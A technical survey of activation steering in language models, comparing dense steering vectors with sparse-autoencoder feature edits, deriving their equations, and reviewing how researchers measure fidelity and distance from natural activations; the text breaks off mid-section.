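# Steering generative models through sparse autoencoder features or dense activations, and the off-manifold problem

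## What steering is and what "off-manifold" means

Activation steering controls a generative model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Dense steering adds a vector computed directly from the activations. Feature steering uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that splits the activations into many features that can be adjusted separately. Either method can put the model into internal states that it never reaches on ordinary inputs, and its output may then become incoherent. Researchers call this the off-manifold problem.

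The best-known example of steering is a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the AI company Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature that becomes active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they turned it up. They did not give the model a hidden instruction to bring up the bridge or retrain it on texts about San Francisco. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), lists some of the model's replies. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

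Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had published the method two days earlier in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). When they fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Setting a feature to around a hundred times its maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

### How an internal change reaches the output

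A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each vector on its own. The unembedding then converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

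Steering is easy because the layers do not replace the vector that reaches them. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a sum:

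$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the terms inside the sum are what each layer's attention part and MLP added. The value of $h_\ell$ for one token is that token's activation at layer $\ell$. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling that models apply before a layer uses the stream.)

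Anyone with access to the running model can add another term to this sum. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ halfway up the stack, the next layer receives $h_\ell + v$ and computes its contribution from that edited input. The vector also reaches later layers, since information in the stream persists until a layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Attention then spreads the effect to other tokens. Researchers commonly repeat the edit at every position, and each token the steered model produces becomes part of its next input, so both intended and unwanted effects build up over a reply.

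### Concepts as directions

The choice of which vector to add usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reads such results as a sign that properties like gender and royalty each have a direction. If so, an activation's length along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should make the model express the concept more.

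Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. There is good evidence for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and intervening on a single direction can change behaviour, including whether a model refuses a request. The strong version has a growing list of counterexamples, but steering only requires the weak version to hold for the concept being steered. Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't specify how far activations can move along a direction before the relation between direction and concept breaks down.

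Dense steering applies the hypothesis directly. The simplest method, difference of means (DiffMean), subtracts the average activation on texts that don't show a concept from the average on texts that do. This works for any concept that someone has thought of and can collect examples for, but it doesn't identify the other concepts in the model.

Individual neurons don't provide that inventory either, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a recent attempt to chart every connection in a transformer, compares the residual stream to a wide radio band with millions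 of nearly interference-free channels.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

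This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A model can tolerate or filter out that much noise when few features are active together. But if steering pushes one feature to ten times its usual strength, the false reading on each neighbour rises to 3.1, well above what the neighbour would show if its own concept were present. In a real residual stream, the overlaps are far smaller, but each feature has vastly more neighbours.

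### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, an activation is a blend of a few active concepts from a much larger set. An SAE separates them in two steps. Its encoder computes a value for each of a very large number of features from the activation, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder, which has one fixed direction per feature, multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds the results, along with a constant, to rebuild the activation.

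Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing the original activation closely and penalises feature activity, so that almost all features stay at zero on any one token. The SAE learns its features without being given any concepts in advance, and researchers label them afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts that activate each one most.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The Golden Gate feature came from the largest SAE, in which about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

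The error term is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Since the SAE explains at least 65% of the variance, the error can account for up to 35%. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction would discard this error. Templeton and colleagues therefore split the activation into reconstruction and error, changed the chosen feature's value in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. The net effect is to shift the activation along that feature's decoder direction.

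The effect of such a shift has to be tested, since a feature could respond reliably to a concept and still have no function in the model. When a feature that responds to bugs in computer code was set to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When the feature was set to minus five times its maximum, the model was given a program with a misspelt variable and predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

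### Leaving the natural region

The activations that a model produces at one layer, over all ordinary text, are points in a space of thousands of dimensions. These points seem to gather in a thin, curved region, which researchers call the activation manifold. A steering vector moves a point in a straight line, so if the region is thin, a large enough move takes the point outside it.

The days of the week make a convenient example. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined activations of the open model Llama 3.1 8B and found smooth curves where the linear picture predicts separate directions, with the days lying on a ring. Take the arrow from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along it, a point sits near the empty middle of the ring, where no day's activations lie. At twice the arrow's length the point is outside the ring altogether. (The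 word "manifold" promises more mathematical order than anyone has established. Bhalla and colleagues describe it as partly convention and "partly hope".)

Moving activations outside the natural region matters because the later layers were trained only on activations that the earlier layers produced from real text. Training put no direct constraint on what they compute from other activations. They may well extrapolate sensibly close to the natural region, but there is no particular reason to expect this far from it. Normalisation makes the problem worse because it rescales every activation to a standard size. When the added vector is much longer than the original activation, little of the original survives the rescaling, and its information about what the text was about is largely lost.

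Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trade-off in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. Larger edits move the activation further towards the concept but risk pushing it off the manifold and making the output less fluent. In one of their examples, a model is steered with an SAE feature for scientific testing methods. The output is roughly on topic but no longer fluent, and it keeps returning to "the determination of the method for the determination of the method".

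Taken literally, almost every edit is off-manifold. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved under fairly mild assumptions that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so the activations they can produce are isolated points, and shifting one of these points by a vector will practically never land exactly on another. This is true of gentle, successful steering as well as steering that produces gibberish, so exact reachability cannot distinguish the two. Any useful account of the problem therefore needs a measure of how far an edit strays.

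Editing SAE features can also push activations off-manifold. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects typically required feature values beyond any they had observed on real text. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary processing several related features might be active together. If so, a single-feature edit creates an unnatural combination of features even before the value becomes extreme. Bhalla and colleagues add that a feature may describe only a small patch of a curved manifold, in which case pushing that feature alone moves the activation off the manifold instead of along it.

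### Two failures that look alike

A steered model may produce bad output because the steering direction is wrong, even if the activation has not moved too far. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested dense steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in roughly the same direction, and when the two groups separated cleanly along the steering vector. When the differences point in conflicting directions, their average has no clear meaning. Braun's explanation is that no single direction approximates such behaviours well. If this is right, adjusting the steering strength will not make the vector reliable.

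Steering with an SAE feature can miss the concept named in the feature's label, because the label describes the inputs that activate the encoder, while steering uses the decoder direction.

With a good direction, the concept appears at moderate strength, and the text breaks down only when the strength is raised past some point. With a poor direction, the concept doesn't appear, and an experimenter may keep raising the strength until the model produces gibberish. The final outputs can be indistinguishable, so someone who saw only the last output from the poor direction could easily blame the distance rather than the direction.

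Steering can fail because the direction is bad or because the edit moves the activation too far from its natural region. One way to tell these cases apart is to keep the direction, bring the edited activation back towards that region, and check whether the concept now appears in readable text. Luo and colleagues tried this on SAE features and got more of the concept at the same fluency. Distance was therefore part of the problem with those features, though some of the directions may also have been bad.

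### What the evidence has to settle

There is some reason to expect sparse edits to stay closer to natural activations than dense ones, but sparsity doesn't guarantee it. An SAE learns its decoder directions by reconstructing natural activations, so each direction is at least a component of such activations, and editing one feature leaves the other features and the error term unchanged. However, sparsity refers only to how many features change, and setting one feature to ten times its maximum can still move the activation a long way.

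The early comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity* does not help much here. It took seven cases in which feature steering had already worked and built a dense vector for each from a handful of examples. The dense vectors did equally well in two cases and gave no useful steering in the other five. Choosing cases where feature steering had worked favours feature steering, and the paper notes that dense vectors built from more data might do as well or better. The comparison also did not measure distance from natural activations.

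Staying close to the model's normal activations can't be the only aim of steering, because an unedited model is perfectly natural and shows no steering. Some departure may even be necessary, given that the model generates text describing itself as a bridge only when a feature is set far outside its normal range. However, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving activations along the curved region gives outputs that resemble the model's ordinary behaviour, while straight-line steering strays far from it. Users of steering want the output both to look natural and to contain the concept, and a method can improve one while worsening the other.

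## The two kinds of edit, written as equations

A dense edit adds a fixed vector to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The standard form of feature steering reduces to the same equation, even though it involves an encoder, a decoder and a value for each feature. In that case, $v$ comes from the SAE and $\alpha$ varies from token to token.

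### Where dense vectors come from

DiffMean sets $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) starts from matched pairs of texts, one with the desired behaviour and one without. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, write its vector as the average difference over a set $D$ of pairs:

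$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)\in D}\left(h(p^+) - h(p^-)\right)$$

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so CAA and DiffMean give the same vector when they use the same examples and token positions. Matching the texts helps because anything they share, such as their topic, tends to cancel.

A probe is a linear classifier that uses $w \cdot h + b$ to predict whether a text shows the concept. Its weight vector $w$ can also serve as $v$, though a direction that detects a concept well may not produce it well. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that a classifier's weights may reflect more than the signal of interest. A probe may put weight on a direction that contains no information about the concept if doing so cancels noise in its prediction.

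Liu and colleagues found that the better vector for steering Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, depended on the task. On a task where the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, the CAA vector raised the success rate from 41% to 60%, while the probe's weights raised it only to 42%. On sentiment, the probe did slightly better than CAA (45% against 42%).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Researchers can run it on activations from texts with and without the concept, or on the differences between pairs. It gives the concept's direction only if the concept is the main thing that varies. It also doesn't determine the sign, so researchers have to check which way the concept increases.

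The length of an edit depends on the length of $v$ as well as on $\alpha$. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rescales every vector to length 1, so $\alpha$ is the length of the edit. The ratio $\alpha/\lVert h\rVert$ then gives the edit's size relative to the activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* rescales activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation would then have a length of about 64. An edit with $\alpha = 6$ would be about a tenth as long as that activation, and one with $\alpha = 64$ would be about the same length.

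Models are also more sensitive to some directions than to others. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) therefore chose $\alpha$ separately for each vector when they collected data on the effects of many vectors for *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They picked the value that raised the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.5.

### What the sparse autoencoder computes

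Papers on SAEs usually write $x$ for the activation, $z$ for the list of feature values and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder are then:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}(z) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weights and constants, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes negative values. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a learned threshold for each feature, and a top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values. The average number of active features is the SAE's L0.

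*Scaling Monosemanticity* trains its SAEs to minimise the following loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could lower the penalty by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, without making the features any sparser.

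This penalty falls when fewer features are active, but also when the same features are active at lower values. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes how this leads the SAE to learn feature values that are too small, a bias called shrinkage, which adds to the reconstruction error. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, avoids this incentive by penalising the number of active features instead of their values.

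In this notation, the error term is $e = x - \hat{x}(z)$.

### Three ways to edit one feature

The recipe in *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamps a feature, meaning that it sets the feature's value to a chosen number at every token. Jørgensen and Hansen write it as an equation. If $z'$ is a copy of $z$ in which feature $f$ has the value $\alpha$, the edited activation is:

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + e$$

The chosen value can be negative, although the encoder never outputs negative values.

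A second recipe omits the error and passes $\hat{x}(z')$ straight to the next layer. A third doesn't run the SAE during generation. It adds the decoder direction like any dense vector, so that $x' = x + \alpha d_f$. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses this third recipe for its main SAE results and tests clamping separately.

Substituting the definition of $e$ into the clamping formula shows how the three are related:

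$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + x - \hat{x}(z) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

The two reconstructions differ only in feature $f$, so the constant and all the other features cancel, leaving the original activation plus a multiple of one decoder direction. This result is exact however badly the SAE reconstructs $x$, because the decoder is linear and the reconstruction error is the same before and after the edit. Clamping one feature is therefore a dense edit along a learned direction, with strength $\alpha - z_f$.

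This strength depends on the token, because $z_f$ does. On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping adds the full $\alpha d_f$, as the third recipe does. If the feature already has the value $\alpha$, clamping changes nothing, and if it is higher, clamping lowers it. The dependence matters less when $\alpha$ is large. If $\alpha$ is ten times the feature's maximum, the strength varies only between nine and ten times that maximum.

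*AxBench* also tried a version of clamping that raises a feature to the target but never lowers it, and found no significant difference in steering performance. This is unsurprising given the identity, since the two versions differ only when a feature's natural value exceeds the steering target, which seldom happens.

The difference is much larger when the aim is to suppress a concept. Clamping a feature to zero removes $z_f d_f$ from tokens where the feature is active and leaves the other tokens unchanged. Subtracting a fixed multiple of $d_f$ also shifts tokens where the concept was absent and there was nothing to remove.

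### A worked example

Suppose activations have two dimensions and an SAE has two features, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no constant. For the activation $x = (3, 1)$, the encoder gives $z = (2, 1)$. The reconstruction is $2(1,0) + 1(0.6,0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$, so the error is $e = (0.4, 0.2)$.

Clamping the second feature to 6 makes the decoder output $2(1,0) + 6(0.6,0.8) = (5.6, 4.8)$, and adding the error back gives $(6, 5)$. The identity gives the same answer in one step, since $(3,1) + (6-1)(0.6,0.8) = (6,5)$. The table compares the three recipes for this target and for a target of 1, the feature's original value.

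| Recipe | Edited activation | Result with $\alpha = 6$ | Result with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp and add the error back | $x + (\alpha - z_f)d_f$ | (6, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Clamp and omit the error | $x + (\alpha - z_f)d_f - e$ | (5.6, 4.8) | (2.6, 0.8) |
| Add the decoder direction | $x + \alpha d_f$ | (6.6, 5.8) | (3.6, 1.8) |

The edit also changes the activation along the first feature's direction. Clamping with the error added back moves the activation by $(3, 4)$, which includes a shift of 3 along $d_1$. The activation's extent along $d_1$ therefore doubles from 3 to 6, even though the first feature's value stays at 2. A later layer that responds to $d_1$ will respond as if the first concept had become stronger. In general, clamping feature $f$ shifts the activation along any other unit-length direction $d_i$ by $(\alpha - z_f)\,d_f \cdot d_i$, so overlapping directions interfere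 even when the other features' values are unchanged.

The last column shows the effect of omitting the error. Setting the feature to the value it already had should leave the activation unchanged, but the second recipe moves it from $(3, 1)$ to $(2.6, 0.8)$. This shift is the same at every steering strength, and it can be large. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* miss at most 35% of the variance. If an SAE misses that much, its error is typically about 59% (the square root of 0.35) as long as the activation's distance from the average activation.

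### Editing a group of features

The identity extends to any group $G$ of features:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in G}(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

(*Beyond Interpretability*, a 2025 study of vision encoders, relies on a similar cancellation: its method amplifies the active features, decodes them and subtracts the original reconstruction.)

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, used the group form to transfer grammatical number between sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the values of 12 features from a sentence with a plural subject into a matching sentence with a singular one, or the reverse. They then checked whether the verb the model made more likely had switched between "is" and "are".

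The feature values in such an edit depend on how the researcher computes them, and edits of equal length to the same features can differ in effect. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder's own values with values that they refitted to reconstruct the activation at least as well. They rescaled each refitted edit to the same total length as the encoder's edit, but across 304 inputs the effects still differed by an average of 0.181 logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). When they matched the edits by how much each changed the next-token probabilities overall, the difference fell to 0.021. Matching by length also lost 11 of the 175 flips that the encoder's edit had produced, while matching by probabilities lost none. Matching by probabilities requires the model's output on the input being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic tool.

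If the amount $c_i$ added to each feature is the same for every token, the edit adds a single dense vector, $v = \sum_i c_i d_i$. The SAE helps design this vector, but the steered model can run without it. The hard part is choosing the features and their amounts.

Most methods compare feature values on texts with and without the concept and keep the $k$ features with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues found that adding more features did not reliably help. Success rates mostly rose at first as $k$ increased from 100 towards 1,500, then levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues also built 32 sets, each combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100 features.

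They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some of which get low scores. They therefore add features whose decoder directions are close to those of the top-scoring features, and weight them by similarity. The gains were mostly small. For example, in Gemma-2-2B, the method raised one baseline's success rate on sentiment from 44.4% to 46.4%.

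### Using features as targets

Adding a feature's decoder direction doesn't necessarily make the model write text that activates the feature. Chalnev and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on months, as in "1st of January". When they steered with its decoder direction, the model produced the digits of years. The direction promoted what follows the concept, which makes sense because the feature is active only when a month follows a day, and a year usually comes next.

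Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), uses the SAE to measure the effects of steering. They steer the model with a vector, let it generate text, feed that text back through the model and encode the resulting activations. The difference between the average feature values on steered and unsteered text is the vector's effect, $y$. They measured it for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear function that predicts the effect of any vector $s$:

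$$\hat{y} = sM + b$$

Column $M_j$ of the matrix is the direction that most increases the predicted value of feature $j$. The constant $b$ contains the predicted effects that do not depend on which vector someone adds. To target feature $j$, SAE-TS combines the two:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

The first term promotes the target, and the second counteracts the general side effects, since $Mb$ is the direction that would increase them most. The result, rescaled to length 1, is an ordinary dense vector.

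Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA), the method of Soo and colleagues, replaces the single target with a profile of many features. It starts with a difference of means in feature space:

$$v_{\text{diff}} = \text{mean}\left[z(x^+)\right] - \text{mean}\left[z(x^-)\right]$$

FGAA encodes the activations first and then subtracts. If it encoded the difference instead, the encoder could not represent a decrease in a feature as a negative value. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that encoding steering vectors directly can be misleading.

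FGAA then drops any features in the profile that are active on more than 1% of tokens, because these tend to dominate the difference without being specific to the task. It also drops features that are most active on the beginning-of-text marker, and keeps only the largest increases and decreases among the rest. Finally, it replaces $M_j$ in the SAE-TS formula with $Mv_{\text{target}}$, where $v_{\text{target}}$ is the filtered profile.

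Soo and colleagues compared the methods on nine steering goals, such as anger, London and weddings. An AI judge rated how well each text met the goal and how coherent it was. The score was the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. On Gemma-2-2B, FGAA averaged 0.47, SAE-TS 0.37, CAA 0.22 and the plain decoder direction 0.14. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, FGAA averaged 0.40, SAE-TS 0.35, CAA 0.27 and the decoder direction 0.23, though CAA scored highest on three of the nine goals.

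The plain decoder direction did worst on average in both models, and the two methods that used SAE features as targets did best. SAE features were apparently more useful for specifying the desired text than for supplying a direction. However, the test was narrow, since every text began with "I think" and ran to 33 tokens. Soo and colleagues also tuned the number of features in FGAA's profile, which isn't possible with the single-feature methods.

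*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) designs a steering vector without generating text. The method records how often each feature is active on a starting dataset and on a target dataset. It then predicts how adding $v = \sum_i c_i d_i$ would change the starting frequencies, using only the SAE's weights and the recorded frequencies. A formula gives the best coefficients $c_i$ for any set of features, and the method adds features one at a time, choosing whichever brings the predicted frequencies closest to the target.

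Morise also limits how far the predicted frequencies may move from those of a reference collection, and excludes any feature that would exceed the limit. This builds some naturalness into the choice of vector, but only for the frequencies of individual features. Features could each be active at a normal rate and still appear in combinations that never occur naturally. In the main experiment, which steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seven types of question, fluency still fell at high steering strengths.

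### Edits that adapt to the token

Other methods run the SAE during generation and change the features according to their current values. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, call theirs sparse representation engineering (SRE). They encode pairs of prompts with opposite attributes and sort the features into two sets. $I^+$ contains features that are active on at least one positive prompt and on no negative prompt, and $I^-$ contains the reverse. During generation, SRE raises each feature in $I^+$ by $k$ times its average value on the positive prompts, $\bar{z}_j^{+}$, and sets each feature in $I^-$ to zero. It then decodes the result without the error term. The same algebra as before shows what this does to the activation:

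$$x' = x + k\sum_{j\in I^+}\bar{z}_j^{+}d_j - \sum_{j\in I^-}z_j d_j - e$$

The first sum is a fixed dense vector. The second removes unwanted features only where they are active, and the last term discards the error.

He and colleagues tested SRE on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, with 200 prompts in each of three areas. On harmful requests, SRE raised the refusal rate from 94% to 100%, while CAA raised it to 99%, a difference of two prompts. SRE also added fewer grammatical errors. The rate per hundred tokens rose from 0.78 to 0.95 with SRE and to 1.18 with CAA. Omitting the SAE's reconstruction error therefore did not make SRE worse than a dense edit on this measure. The omission may still account for some of the added mistakes, but the baselines did not include an SAE reconstruction with no features changed, which would have isolated its effect.

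Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025), in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, adjust all the feature values by optimisation. They edit the model's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. For each class of text $k$, they average the feature values over labelled examples to get a prototype $c_k$. They then define the probability that the current values $z$ belong to the target class $T$, which is higher the closer $z$ is to that class's prototype. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, use squared distances:

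$$P_T = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - c_T\rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2)}$$

The method repeatedly moves $z$ in the direction that increases $\log P_T$, with a step size $\eta$, until the gradient is close to zero. It then decodes $z$ without the error term. The gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\left(c_T - \sum_k P_k c_k\right)$$

With two classes, this equals $2(1 - P_T)(c_T - c_{\text{other}})$. Every step moves along the difference between the two class means in feature space, and the steps get smaller as $P_T$ approaches 1. The optimisation is therefore DiffMean on SAE features, with a strength that adapts to the input. Because it adds this difference to the existing values, it keeps much of the token-specific information. Replacing $z$ with the prototype would discard that information, which fits the reported finding that replacement made the outputs less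 varied.

The SAE produces a sparse $z$ to start with, but the update does not force $z$ to stay sparse or even non-negative. A prototype is an average over many examples, so it can have many more non-zero features than any single activation, and each step can change all of those features.

The 2026 paper also reports that, at a fixed strength $\eta$, editing the residual stream changed activations in later layers ten to a hundred times as much, relative to their length, as editing queries did. But the same $\eta$ can produce initial edits of different sizes in the two places, so some of this gap may come from the size of the edit rather than its location.

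## How control, fidelity and distance from natural activations are measured

Researchers separately measure reconstruction fidelity, distance from natural activations and control over the output, because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Reconstruction fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is the squared error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, but its scale varies between models and layers. Dividing by the variance of the activations gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

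$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

An SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$ has an FVU of 1. Researchers report the reconstruction error together with L0 because an SAE can usually lower its error by using more features. L0 only counts active features, so it doesn't measure how strongly they activate or whether they correspond to anything meaningful.

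Squared error also treats every direction alike, but a large error may be harmless if later layers ignore it, while a small one may change the next word. To check this, researchers run the model with reconstructions in place of the activations and measure the rise in its loss on ordinary text:

$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p(y_t) - \log \hat{p}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual next token, $p$ is the model's normal probability for it and $\hat{p}$ is the probability with reconstructions. Luo and colleagues measured a rise of 0.198 for an SAE trained on Llama 8B, which means the probability of the actual next token fell by geometric average to about 82% of its normal value.

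The loss depends only on the correct token. Suppose the model gives three candidates probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the reconstruction changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first candidate is correct, the loss doesn't change at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{\hat{p}(v)}$$

In this example it equals 0.42. But KL divergence doesn't indicate whether the new predictions are better or worse.

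None of these measures involves changing a feature, so they bear only indirectly on steering. A high-fidelity SAE can still have a poor decoder direction for the concept someone wants to steer.

### How far one edit strays

The Euclidean distance $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ between the edited and original activations measures the size of an edit, but not whether the result is natural. Replacing an activation with one from an unrelated sentence can be a very large edit, yet the new activation is natural by definition. A much smaller edit can produce an unnatural activation if it points in a direction along which natural activations hardly vary.

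The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring each direction relative to its natural spread:

$$d_M(x') = \sqrt{(x'-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x'-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) first reduces the number of dimensions with PCA, then counts an activation as in-distribution if its Mahalanobis distance is below the 95th percentile of the distances for natural activations. This works well if the natural activations form an ellipsoid that gets sparser away from its centre. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes this shape in its proof, so that points at the same Mahalanobis distance have the same density. The assumption fails if the activations form a ring, because their mean then lies in the empty middle.

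Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use several local measures instead. One of them approximates the manifold near each natural activation $x_i$ by a flat surface, its tangent space. They find the activation's nearest neighbours, run PCA on them and keep enough components to explain 95% of the local variance. If $P_i$ projects onto those components and $x_i$ is the natural activation nearest to $x'$, the deviation is:

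$$D_{\text{tan}}(x') = \lVert (I-P_i)(x'-x_i)\rVert$$

To see how the measures differ, suppose natural activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an edit starts from $(1, 0)$.

| Edited activation | Euclidean distance from the original | Mahalanobis distance | Tangent-space deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 0)$, on the opposite side of the ring | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| $(0, 0)$, in the empty middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
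| $(1.2, 0)$, just outside the ring | 0.2 | 1.70 | 0.2 |

Only the longest edit ends on the ring. Mahalanobis distance is smallest in the empty middle of the ring, so it makes that point look the most natural. The tangent-space deviation is correct for all three edits, though whether 0.2 is large depends on how thick the ring is.

The tangent-space measure fails in a case that matters for steering. Suppose natural activations lie along a straight segment, from the concept being absent to its being fully present. Pushing the activation to ten times the segment's length keeps it on the same line, so its tangent-space deviation is zero. (The formula printed by Grant and colleagues has a further problem. It takes the smallest deviation over all natural activations, although their text describes using the nearest one. Any point outside a circle lies on one of the circle's tangents, so on a ring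 the printed version would give almost every outside point a score near zero.)

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also reports a "tangent space deviation", but computes it as the average distance to the nearest natural activations. This does detect overshooting along a line, but it also penalises rare natural activations, which have few close neighbours. The paper uses this measure only on artificial manifolds, whose true shape was known.

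Another measure, the ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance, shows how curved a real model's activation space is. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. The ratio is 1 on a flat surface and $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, for opposite points on a ring. A high ratio suggests that straight-line steering risks leaving the manifold, but it does not measure how far a particular edit has moved off it.

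Distance can also be measured in the model's outputs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* uses naturalness energy, which *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) defines as the accumulated distance from plausible outputs along a steering path.

### Comparing sets of activations

Other measures compare a whole set of edited or reconstructed activations with a set of natural ones. The Fréchet distance uses the two sets' means and covariances:

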